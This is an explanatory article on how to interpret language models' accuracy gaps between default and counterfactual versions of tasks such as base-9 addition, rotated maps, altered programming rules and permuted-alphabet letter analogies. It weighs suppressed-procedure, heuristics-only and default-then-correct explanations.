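# Interpreting performance gaps between default and counterfactual versions of a task

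## Default and counterfactual versions of a task

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The user gives it a prompt, which is a question or instruction, and takes the continuation as the answer. In chain-of-thought, or step-by-step, answering, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

Language models often do worse at a familiar task when one of its usual conditions changes. Addition is the standard example. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost without error in base 10 but got most such sums wrong when the prompt asked for base 9. People have drawn quite different conclusions from drops like this, and identifying exactly what changes between the two versions and what stays the same helps explain why.

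### One sum in two bases

In base 10, each place in a numeral is worth ten times the place to its right, and the digits run from 0 to 9. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the digits run from 0 to 8. The base-9 numeral 27 therefore means two nines and seven, or twenty-five, and 62 means six nines and two, or fifty-six.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In both bases, the right-hand column, 7 + 2, adds up to nine. Base 10 has a digit for nine, so the adder writes 9, carries nothing, and gets 8 from the 2 + 6 in the left-hand column. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and nine is written as 10, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1 again, giving 100. Converted to base 10, the base-9 sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which matches the value of 100 in base 9.

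Addition follows the same method in base 10 and base 9, and only the base B differs. For column digits a and b and an incoming carry c, the adder divides a + b + c by B, writes the remainder and carries the quotient. Someone who uses this method can switch to base 9 or base 7 by changing B, which isn't possible for someone who has only memorized that 27 + 62 is 89.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) writes a task as a function f of an input x and a set of background assumptions w, called a world. For example, f(27 + 62, base 10) = 89 and f(27 + 62, base 9) = 100. The *default version* of a task is f under the assumptions made in most text. A *counterfactual version* is the same f with one of those assumptions changed and the change stated in the prompt. The *gap* is accuracy on the default version minus accuracy on the counterfactual version, in percentage points. A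 model that gets 98 percent of its sums right in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9 has a gap of 59 points.

A "counterfactual" condition here is one that is less common than the default, and it need not be outlandish or new to the model. Base 9, for example, is in plenty of textbooks. Wu and colleagues deliberately picked conditions that exist somewhere in the world, and they did not try to guarantee that these were absent from a model's training data.

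The word "counterfactual" also has an older use, and the two get confused. Many tests of "counterfactual reasoning" ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) puts open-ended questions of this kind to six recent models, and the best, GPT-5.5, scores 64.62. That score may well reflect a weakness, but it is not a gap in the sense used here, because the questions have no default versions to compare it with.

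### The experiments of 2023

Wu and colleagues introduced the method of comparing the two versions across many tasks, using eleven pairs. In arithmetic, they compared two-digit addition in base 10 with addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and had models both run and write programs in it. In other pairs, they changed the word order of English sentences, the truth of the premises in a logic problem, the tuning of a guitar, the key of a well-known melody or a rule of the card game SET. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They ran nearly every task with two prompts, one plain and one that added "Let's think step by step."

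A model might fail only because it has not picked up the changed condition. Each pair therefore came with a *comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the change. In the base 9 check, the model has to give the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, so a model that answers 20 has at least picked up the base. In the ThonPy check, the model might have to give item 4 of the string "qrstu", which is "t" when counting starts at 1 and "u" in ordinary Python.

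Three of the pairs give an idea of the results. The addition test had 1,000 sums per base. In the spatial test the prompt described where three objects lay by compass direction and asked for their coordinates, first with east pointing right as on any map and then with the whole map turned through 180 degrees. In the chess test the model judged whether a four-move opening was legal, first from the normal starting position and then with knights and bishops swapped. The scores for GPT-4, in percent, were these:

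| Task | Prompt | Default | Counterfactual | Gap | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 10 and base 9 | plain | 100.0 | 23.4 | 76.6 | 90.0 |
| Addition, base 10 and base 9 | step by step | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Coordinates, usual map and map turned 180° | plain | 79.0 | 6.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Coordinates, usual map and map turned 180° | step by step | 98.0 | 9.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
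| Chess openings, usual and swapped pieces | plain | 73.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 100.0 |
| Chess openings, usual and swapped pieces | step by step | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100.0 |

The chess gap is arguably the worst of the three, although it looks the mildest. Half of the openings were legal, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 named the new squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, but it judged openings from that position hardly better than chance.

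The size of a performance gap depends on how answers are scored. On the map task with step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 89 points when an answer counted only if all three objects were in the right place. When each object was scored separately, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 36.0%, a gap of 63 points.

Asking GPT-4 to work step by step narrowed the gap on the addition task. On the other two tasks it widened the gap, because it helped a lot on the default version and barely at all on the counterfactual one. Some of GPT-4's gaps were smaller. On logic problems, for example, its step-by-step score fell from 98.8 to 82.7 when the premises contradicted common sense.

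GPT-4 failed the base-9 comprehension check one time in ten, so misunderstanding the base cannot by itself account for its 60-point drop. The checks rule out less for the weaker models. Claude 1.3 fell from 98.7 to 0.9 in base 9 with step-by-step prompts, but it also failed more than half of the base-9 checks, so part of its drop may come from not understanding the base. Passing a check also shows only that a model can use the changed condition in an easy question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the easy questions by intuition, and at least one of them, the ThonPy check, is itself a small exercise in running a program.

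### What Wu and colleagues concluded

Wu and colleagues argue that if the two versions of a task are equally hard, a drop in performance on the counterfactual version shows that the model has overfitted to the default, meaning that what it learned works under the usual conditions but does not carry over to others. A model with a general method of adding should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. Wu and colleagues found a drop in almost every case and concluded that the models' abilities rested at least in part on procedures specific to the default conditions.

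The qualifier "at least in part" matters because counterfactual scores, though low, were above chance on most tasks. "Reasoning or Reciting?" presents this as a sign that some skill does transfer. It also reports that default and counterfactual scores tended to rise and fall together as problems became easier or harder. It therefore concludes that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in the same model. Later writers have often cited the paper only for its evidence of reciting.

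### Where the gaps stand now

All four of those models are long out of date, and some of the gaps have closed, most clearly on simple exercises with number bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), a paper about linguistic puzzles, includes a small side experiment on four OpenAI models of increasing strength. The models were given problems in a range of bases, with letters or random symbols in the text. The two newest, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved every problem in every base, so neither showed a gap.

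Longer calculations can be harder in base 7 than in base 10, at least for small and mid-sized models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in both bases, with 32 tries at each problem. The base-7 prompts spelled out the rule for carrying. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, including the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 tries on an average of 40 percent of the problems, the worst result of the four combinations of base and operation. The limit on answer length may explain some of these failures. Answers were cut off at 10,240 tokens (short chunks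 of text), and base-7 multiplications used 7,391 on average, so a fair number of attempts could have been cut off before reaching an answer.

A single gap should be quoted with care, because its size can depend on how many tries the model gets. In the same experiment, the smallest model solved 8 percent of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on its first try and 98 percent within 32 tries. Random guessing does not explain the increase, since such a sum can take several hundred values. The model looks almost incapable of adding in base 7 if it is given only one try per problem, but its gap to base 10 is just 2 points with 32 tries.

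The evidence on arithmetic is harder to interpret for stronger models. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recast the number-base problems of Wu and colleagues as questions about cause and effect, with the base as the cause. The models were given the correct analysis of the earlier steps and asked for the final outcome under the changed base. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 82.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 65.4. F1 combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. There is no matching score for plain base-10 addition in the same format, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 lost 17 points because of the base or the format.

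Programs with altered rules show the largest remaining drops. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven leading models the complete formal rules of a small C-like language and asked what a program would leave in memory at the end. One altered version swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that plus subtracts, minus adds and "less than" means "greater than". Accuracy reached 90 percent under the standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points, but that drop combines the effects of altered rules and more complex programs. The typical hand-written program has 19 lines and the typical machine-generated one has 794, and a model could make more mistakes on the longer programs even under the standard rules. The gap due to the altered rules alone may therefore be smaller.

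They also replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian-Albanian script, which hardly any training text contains, so the new symbols had no earlier meaning to interfere. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tests open models on a related question, whether a program breaks the rules supplied with it, and finds especially poor performance with both swapped and replaced symbols. Interference from a symbol's usual meaning can explain the trouble with swapped symbols, but it is a much less obvious explanation for the trouble with replaced ones.

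Smaller models can show wide gaps even after training aimed at reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on problems whose rules contradict fact. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2 to 36.0. The paper concludes that models recite memorized knowledge when they should apply the new rule, and it cites their written reasoning as support. But its test also counts a large drop as confirmation of reciting, which builds the interpretation into the measurement.

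On text tasks, good models no longer have difficulty with short exercises in unusual bases. In the most recent comparisons, though, long calculations were still difficult for small models, and so were programs with redefined symbols for models more generally. Most of these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier, and they do not show how far the strongest systems of late 2026 have closed the remaining gaps.

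### One gap, several causes

A gap applies to one model, one task and one changed assumption, and it can vanish when any of the three is different, so it doesn't show whether AI can reason in general. Even in 2023, when the map was rotated 180 degrees, GPT-4's score fell from 98 to 9 while PaLM-2's rose from 84 to 91. Testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of how well language models handle rotated maps.

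Suppose a model reliably scores 98 percent on addition in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9. It could have a sound method for adding in any base but mistakenly use base 10 on about six sums in ten. It could also lack such a method, and instead recall base-10 sums and apply a half-learned adjustment that gives the right answer about four times in ten. Or base 9 might require more steps, each with its own chance of error. All three would produce the same scores, so telling them apart requires other information about the model.

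## The two readings and what each predicts

A clearer prompt might stop a model from slipping into base 10, but it is unlikely to give the model a whole method it lacks. Researchers need to state each possible explanation of a gap fairly exactly to find tests like this, where the explanations predict different results.

### The suppressed-procedure reading

On the *suppressed-procedure reading* of a gap, the model has a *general procedure*, a way of computing the answer that takes the changed assumption as an input and works for many values of it. Column addition with the base as an input is an example. The model also has a *default prior*, a tendency to give the answer that would be right under the default assumptions, regardless of the prompt. When the prompt asks for 27 + 62 in base 9, the procedure gives 100 and the prior favors 89. The gap comes from cases where the model answers 89.

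*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model trained to predict text would have priors of this kind. Such a model estimates which output is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in text generally. A sum has only one right answer, so in a perfect model every other answer would have a fit of zero and commonness would make no difference. Real models estimate the fit imperfectly, so several answers keep some probability and the more common ones have an advantage. The less well a model has learned the task, the bigger this advantage should be.

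McCoy and colleagues suppose only that a model behaves roughly as if it computed the two factors separately. Their argument concerns how common an output is in general, but it extends easily to how common 89 is as the answer to 27 + 62, because nearly all text that contains this sum is in base 10.

### The heuristics-only reading

On the *heuristics-only reading*, the model has no general procedure for the task, only *default-specific heuristics*, which are rules or stored associations that give right answers only under the default assumptions. One example is the stored fact that 27 + 62 = 89. These heuristics can be sophisticated. A model that added ten-digit numbers perfectly by a column method with base ten built in would still lack a general procedure, because the method can't be used with a different base.

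*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a formal argument that comes close to this reading. It splits each question into T, which is 0 if the question is factual and 1 if it is counterfactual, and Z, the rest of the question. The right answer depends on both. The paper argues that models train only on factual data and so learn the answers only for T = 0. That premise is too strong for number bases, because textbooks and programming manuals contain plenty of arithmetic in bases other than 10. The training data therefore include some T = 1 cases, and the argument does not show whether these are enough for a model to learn a general procedure.

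Taken strictly, the heuristics-only reading implies that a model gets almost nothing right when the default and counterfactual answers differ. GPT-4's 39 percent accuracy in base 9 is low but well above zero. A defender of this reading therefore has to allow for some limited ability on the counterfactual version, such as a few memorized base-9 sums or a rough adjustment that sometimes works. The reading still rules out any method that would work equally well in another base.

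### Computing the default answer first

A model might also use a *default-then-correct procedure*, in which it computes the default answer and then adjusts it to the changed assumption. This fits neither reading. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a musician who has to name a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it.

Addition has a correction of this kind too. One can add two-digit base-9 numbers as if they were in base 10, then add 1 if the right-hand column sums to nine or more, and 10 if the left-hand column does, including any carry. For 27 + 62, the base-10 answer is 89. The right-hand column sums to nine, so adding 1 gives 90. With the carry, the left-hand column also sums to nine, so adding 10 gives 100. In any base B below ten, the correction is 10 − B for the right-hand column and ten times that for the left, applied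 when the column's sum reaches B. In base 7, for example, 66 + 50 first gives 116. Only the left-hand column reaches seven, so adding 30 gives 146.

Here the default answer is a step toward the right answer, whereas on the suppressed-procedure reading the two compete. The model also uses the changed assumption, which a model with only default-specific heuristics cannot do. How far the method generalizes depends on the correction. A model that has learned only to add 1 and 10 can handle only base 9. One that computes 10 − B can handle any base B below ten, so it technically meets the definition of having a general procedure, although that procedure relies on base-10 addition.

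This route would produce a gap even in a model with no default prior, because the correction is an extra step that can go wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that this could explain some low scores on their melody task. They add that relying on this route may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

Converting the numbers to base 10 and back is a different method, although it also relies on base-10 addition. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. The model converts them to 48 and 35, adds these to get 83, and converts 83 back to 146. It then checks the result by carrying directly in base 7, without producing the default answer, 116, at any point.

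### Why a gap does not rule out a general procedure

The argument from a gap to a missing procedure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model has a general procedure for a task, it is equally accurate on the default and counterfactual versions.
2. The model is less accurate on the counterfactual version.
3. Therefore, the model has no general procedure for the task.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A large enough test can establish the second premise, but the first is the argument's weak point. Wu and colleagues state both the first premise and the conclusion more cautiously.

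The first premise is true only if the model understands the changed assumption, the procedure is as reliable in base 9 as in base 10, and the procedure determines the answer every time. The procedure may be less reliable in base 9 if base 9 brings an auxiliary demand, meaning something the test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Wu and colleagues checked comprehension and tried to choose counterfactual versions of similar difficulty, but neither precaution ensures that a model uses the procedure it has. If a default prior can override the procedure, the first premise is false, because a model can have a good method for base 9 and still answer 89.

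There is some evidence that this can happen. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "mechanistic interference" for cases where one process inside a model disrupts another that could solve the problem. Its main example is a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At one stage of training, the network already has a general method, but memorized answers still lower its accuracy on new sums. Because the network learned a single task from scratch, the example shows that interference is possible, but not that it is common in language models.

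A language model's default can override information that the model has clearly taken in. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests idioms such as "cold feet" in texts where a distant clue can show that the meaning is literal. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro found the clue in all 50 cases of each condition but still got the meaning wrong in four or five. In all 19 errors on "cold feet", the model involved could identify the literal clue but chose the figurative meaning, as it had when there was no clue. This is good evidence of a default prior, though the prior is fairly weak, given how rarely DeepSeek V4 Pro made the mistake. Interpreting an idiom is not much like calculating, so the result doesn't show whether a prior can override a procedure for addition.

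### An illustration with numbers

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two readings can predict exactly the same gap. The model divides the test items into two kinds. A *conflict item* has different answers in the default and counterfactual versions, such as 27 + 62. An *agreement item* has the same answer in both, such as 23 + 45, which is 68 in both base 10 and base 9.

A two-digit sum in base 9 is an agreement item if neither column reaches nine. Suppose a tester draws the digits uniformly at random, from 0 to 8 for the right-hand column and from 1 to 8 for the left-hand one. The right-hand column has 81 possible pairs, and 45 of them add up to 8 or less. The left-hand column has 64 pairs, and 28 of them do. The share of agreement items is therefore 45/81 × 28/64, or about 24 percent. A model that ignored the base but made no mistakes in base 10 would score about 24 percent.

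On the suppressed-procedure reading, let accuracy on conflict items be

g · σ(s − b)

where g is the reliability of the procedure, s is the strength of the instruction to use base 9 and b is the strength of the default prior. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the instruction and the prior are equally strong, σ(0) is 0.5, and the model follows the instruction half the time.

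The formula fits the Bayesian argument of McCoy and colleagues. Suppose 100 and 89 are the only possible answers. Let s be the logarithm of how many times better 100 fits the prompt than 89 does, and let b be the logarithm of how many times more common 89 is as an answer. Bayes' rule then gives 100 a probability of exactly σ(s − b).

On the heuristics-only reading, let accuracy on conflict items be a constant, h, which covers slips that happen to give the right answer and partial knowledge of base 9. Set g = 0.95, s − b = −1.32 and h = 0.20, and suppose that on either reading the model gets 95 percent of agreement items and 95 percent of base-10 sums right. Since σ(−1.32) is about 0.21, the suppressed-procedure reading predicts an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.21, or about 0.20, on conflict items. Both readings therefore predict an accuracy of 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 0.20, or about 38 percent, on the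 whole base-9 test.

| Accuracy, in percent | Suppressed procedure | Heuristics only |
|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Base 9, agreement items | 95 | 95 |
| Base 9, conflict items | 20 | 20 |
| Base 9, all items | 38 | 38 |
| Base 9, conflict items, with s raised by 2 | 63 | 20 |
| Base 9, all items, with s raised by 2 | 71 | 38 |

Both readings can produce any accuracy on conflict items between 0 and g, one through the value of s − b and the other through the value of h. Reporting agreement and conflict items separately doesn't distinguish the readings, because they match on both. For example, both predict the scores of 90 to 100 percent that GPT-4o and GPT-5 got when *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave them information that agreed with what they had already learned. The default-then-correct procedure can also produce the same figures, if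 the model gets the base-10 sum right 95 percent of the time and the correction right 21 percent of the time.

The two readings predict different results when the instruction gets stronger. Raising s by 2 multiplies the odds of following the instruction by about 7.4, from roughly 1:4 to roughly 2:1. The suppressed-procedure reading predicts that accuracy on the base-9 test then rises to 71 percent, while the heuristics-only reading predicts that it stays at 38 percent.

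The toy model may need different settings for real tests. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 ones, so all of their base-9 sums were conflict items. To match GPT-4's step-by-step scores of 98 percent in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9, the model needs g = 0.98 and either s − b = −0.43 or h = 0.39. On the suppressed-procedure reading, raising s by 2 would then take the base-9 score to 81 percent.

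### Why default-answer errors do not decide the question

A *default-answer error* is a wrong answer on a counterfactual item that would be right in the default version, such as 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9. Both readings predict these errors, so making many of them does not by itself show that a model is reciting.

In the toy model, the default prior prevails on 79 percent of conflict items. If the model then gets the base-10 sum right 95 percent of the time, 75 percent of its answers to conflict items are default-answer errors. These make up about 94 percent of its wrong answers on those items. On the heuristics-only reading, the model applies base-10 heuristics because it has nothing better, and it could give the default answer just as often. A model that computes the default answer first makes the same error whenever it leaves out the correction. A high rate of default-answer errors is good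 evidence that base-10 arithmetic influenced the output, but it does not show whether the model also had a method for base 9.

Even the written reasoning behind an error can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues show the same model getting 66 + 50 in base 7 wrong before they show the correct solution. The model adds 6 and 5 to get 11, divides by 7, and correctly finds a remainder of 4 and a carry of 1. It now has every digit of the right answer, 146, but it gives 116.

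This looks like a default prior overriding a procedure at the last moment. A defender of the heuristics-only reading could reply that the model was imitating textbook wording and could not put the digits together. The rest of the transcript partly supports this reply. When the model writes up its solution, it adds 1 and 1 to get 2 for no good reason, then gives 116 again without using the 2.

### Where the predictions differ

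The accounts make different predictions about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suppressed procedure | Heuristics only | Default-then-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger instruction with no new information | Accuracy on conflict items rises toward g | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy rises if the model makes the correction more often |
| Many values of the changed assumption | Similar accuracy on equally hard values | Good accuracy only on values that are common in text | Depends on how general the correction is |
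| Longer problems | Counterfactual accuracy falls in proportion to default accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy falls much faster | Counterfactual accuracy falls faster, since there are more corrections to make |
| Computation inside the model | Traces of the right answer even when the output is the default answer | No such traces | Traces of the default answer even when the output is right |

None of these tests is decisive alone, because a defender of either reading can usually explain an unwelcome result with an extra assumption.

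In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), GPT-4 had to choose the better of two worked additions, one correct in base 9 and the other in base 10. When the task was in base 9 and the prompt contained only general rules for judging, GPT-4 was right 20 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so it clearly preferred the base-10 answer. When the prompt also included evaluation criteria and a reference answer, its accuracy rose above 90 percent.

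The suppressed-procedure reading predicts this rise, but a reference answer does more than strengthen an instruction. On the heuristics-only reading, the richer prompt could have supplied help that the model lacked, which would raise h. A better test changes the prompt without adding anything about the task. Nguyen and colleagues came close by making a model start its reasoning with a word such as "Okay", which improved performance on addition in unusual bases by up to 60 percent. The word can't have taught the model anything about bases, but it did lead to longer reasoning with more checking, so the gain may come from the extra work rather than from a weaker pull toward base 10.

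If a stronger instruction has no effect, a defender of the suppressed-procedure reading can say it was still too weak to overcome the prior. This reply is always available because there is no independent way to measure s or b, but it becomes less convincing with every reasonable prompt that fails.

**Many values of the changed assumption.** A general procedure should work about as well in one base as in another of similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that all of their models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. That favors the heuristics-only reading. A defender of the suppressed-procedure reading can reply that models have learned what "base 8" means more thoroughly than what "base 9" means, so the instruction has a stronger effect. McCoy and colleagues' argument supports this reply, since it implies that priors matter more on tasks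 a model has learned less well.

Uniformly good results, such as those of GPT-4o and o1-mini in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, are hard to explain on the heuristics-only reading. A defender could suppose that these models stored separate knowledge for each base. Storing whole sums quickly becomes implausible, because base 9 has 5,184 sums of two-digit numbers and 419,904 sums of three-digit numbers. Storing the 81 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying is much more realistic. That would be a real method for adding in base 9, but it would not take the base as an input, so the best test for it uses bases that hardly ever appear in text.

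Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar test with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They first worked out how accurate different kinds of processing should be across all 25 shifts. Perfect rule-following would give 100 percent accuracy on every shift. Reasoning with occasional errors would do worse on shifts that need more steps. Memorization would do best on a shift of 13, by far the most common one online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

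Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used both memorization and a noisy form of reasoning when it decoded shift ciphers letter by letter. Its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered toward 25, where moving one letter forward is equivalent to moving 25 letters back. Accuracy also had a peak at 13, even though that shift needs the most steps. GPT-4 could also use both for addition, in which case neither reading would be right on its own.

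Errors in carrying out a procedure are more likely on longer sums, whatever the base. If the default prior acts once, on the answer as a whole, accuracy on conflict items should remain a fixed fraction of base-10 accuracy. In the toy model, going from two digits to four then lowers base-10 accuracy from 95 to 90 percent and accuracy on conflict items only from 20 to 19 percent. On the heuristics-only reading, the model might have to get each column right by luck, in which case accuracy on conflict items would fall from 20 to 4 percent.

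GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases when Wu and colleagues went from two digits to four. They see this as an effect of memorization. But a defender of the suppressed-procedure reading can assume that the prior acts separately in each column, which also gives 4 percent in the toy model. This assumption predicts some mixed errors. For example, a model that handled the right-hand column of 27 + 62 in base 9 and the left-hand column in base 10 would answer 90. A default-then-correct procedure would also give 90 if the model made only the first correction.

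Tests of how the length of a sum affects accuracy should use only conflict items, because agreement items, which have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, become rarer as sums get longer. Their share drops from 24 percent at two digits to about 4 percent at five, which lowers base-9 scores on either reading.

Liu and colleagues' base-7 multiplication tests show how hard it can be to explain why models do worse on longer problems. One 7-billion-parameter model failed all 32 tries on 6 percent of the three-digit problems and 74 percent of the four-digit ones, possibly because it had reached the limit of what it had memorized. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 14 percent of the six-digit problems on its first try and 84 percent within 32 tries. Those answers have 11 or 12 digits, too many for guessing or remembered products to account for the results, so the model must have had a method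 that worked some of the time. The failures could come from a default prior, ordinary slips in a long calculation, or the limit on answer length.

The most direct test is to look for the right answer, or steps toward it, inside a model that has just given the default answer. Researchers can also check whether a model uses the same components for both versions of a task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) does this for sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, using 13 models. If a model used the same components in base 9 and base 10, that would be some evidence for a general procedure, although a procedure that finds the default answer and then corrects it would share components too.

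Internal evidence also leaves some room for argument. If researchers find traces of the right answer, a defender of the heuristics-only reading can say that the model never uses them. Researchers can test this reply by changing the traces and seeing whether the output changes. If they find no traces, a defender of the suppressed-procedure reading can say that they looked in the wrong place, which is harder to rule out.

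## When the unfamiliar version is also harder

If base-9 addition is harder than base-10 addition, a model with a fully general procedure would do worse in base 9, and so would a model with only heuristics, so the gap would not be evidence for either reading. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the two versions, but they admit that this was not always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

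### Extra work in addition and music

Base 11 needs a digit for ten, usually written A, so addition involves one more symbol than in base 10. Base 9 needs no new digit, but its sums are longer on average. Wu and colleagues raise both points as objections to their own test.

Neither effect looks large enough to explain the gaps. If you add every pair of two-digit numbers in base B, a share of 1/2 + 1/B of the answers have three digits, which is 60 percent in base 10 and 61 percent in base 9. Base 16 has six extra digits and base 11 has one, yet all four models did better in base 16.

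The choice of test items makes a bigger difference. Because Wu and colleagues used only conflict items, every base-9 sum in their test involved a carry, compared with about 76 percent of two-digit base-10 sums drawn at random. GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in base 10, with or without carries, so carrying alone probably doesn't explain its 60-point drop. Carrying could matter more for a weaker model.

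The melody task has a more serious problem. It asks for a particular note of a famous tune in a given key. In C major, "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. Someone who remembers the tune as steps of a scale, 1 1 5 5 6 6 5, can name the third note just as easily in any key, because it is always the fifth note of the scale. But someone who remembers only the C major version has to recall G and then move it up to A to answer in D major.

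This second route is the default-then-correct procedure, which adds a transposition step in the new key. If a model recalls the note correctly with probability r and transposes it correctly with probability t, its accuracy in the new key is r × t. With r = 0.9 and t = 0.8, accuracy falls from 90 to 72 percent. Testing transposition separately would let researchers estimate t and how much of the gap transposition errors explain. The comprehension check, in which the model names a given note of the new scale, covers only part of transposition.

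### Auxiliary demands

Extra work counts as an auxiliary demand only if it lies outside the ability under test. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea from research on children. A child may have the ability being tested but fail because they misunderstand the instructions, forget part of the problem or blurt out the first answer that comes to mind.

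Hu and Frank distinguish auxiliary demands from the difficulty of the task itself. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Turning the same sum into a word problem leaves the arithmetic unchanged but also requires understanding a story. A test with fewer auxiliary demands is a purer measure of the ability being tested, though it isn't necessarily easier.

They also measured the effect in language models by testing the same model in two ways on some reasoning problems. In one, the model had to produce the answer. In the other, they checked which of a few candidate answers the model rated most probable. Models generally did better when ranking candidates, and the difference was largest for models with few parameters or little training. A failure by a small model is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same failure by a large one.

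In visual puzzles, the auxiliary demand can be seeing the picture correctly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) attributes models' poor scores on several such puzzles mainly to trouble with vision and much less to reasoning.

Whether a step is auxiliary depends on what the tester wants to measure. Finding a letter's position in the alphabet is central to a test of counting but arguably incidental to a test of analogy. Researchers have disagreed about this step in a dispute over letter puzzles that began in 2023.

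### One puzzle in two alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows one string of letters changing into another and asks for the same change to a new string. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy. Here is one type of problem in the ordinary alphabet and in a *permuted alphabet*, which has the same letters in a different order:

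| Alphabet | Example | String to change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c | p d i s |

In both rows, the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. In the permuted alphabet, n comes after t and s comes after c. A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d, which is a default-answer error.

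Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 university students a wide range of these puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the average student. It also beat the average of 40 students on *digit matrices*, three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues had designed the digit matrices, so GPT-3 could not have seen them. They concluded that large language models had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the digit-matrix results with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

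In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string puzzles are discussed on the web, so GPT-3 may have learned from similar ones. They gave it problems in the permuted alphabet shown above, with steps of two letters instead of one. For example, x y l k became x y l b, because b is two places after k. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, whose answers use only letters already in the string. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as on the original problems.

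People could clearly use the permuted alphabet, but the experiment is less clear about whether GPT-3 could. The main comparison changed both the alphabet and the step size. The comprehension check was also lenient. Hodel and West took GPT-3 to have understood the permuted alphabet if it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on problems with steps of one. GPT-3 fell below that threshold on problems that required the previous letter.

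Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test using 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and several more made of symbols such as punctuation marks. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and about 260 people recruited online. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, humans got 75.4 percent right and GPT-4 got 45.2 percent.

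Both figures are averages that include the ordinary alphabet, so they don't separate default from counterfactual performance. The change in accuracy between alphabets is more informative. Human accuracy stayed roughly level, while the models did worse with permuted alphabets and especially badly with symbols.

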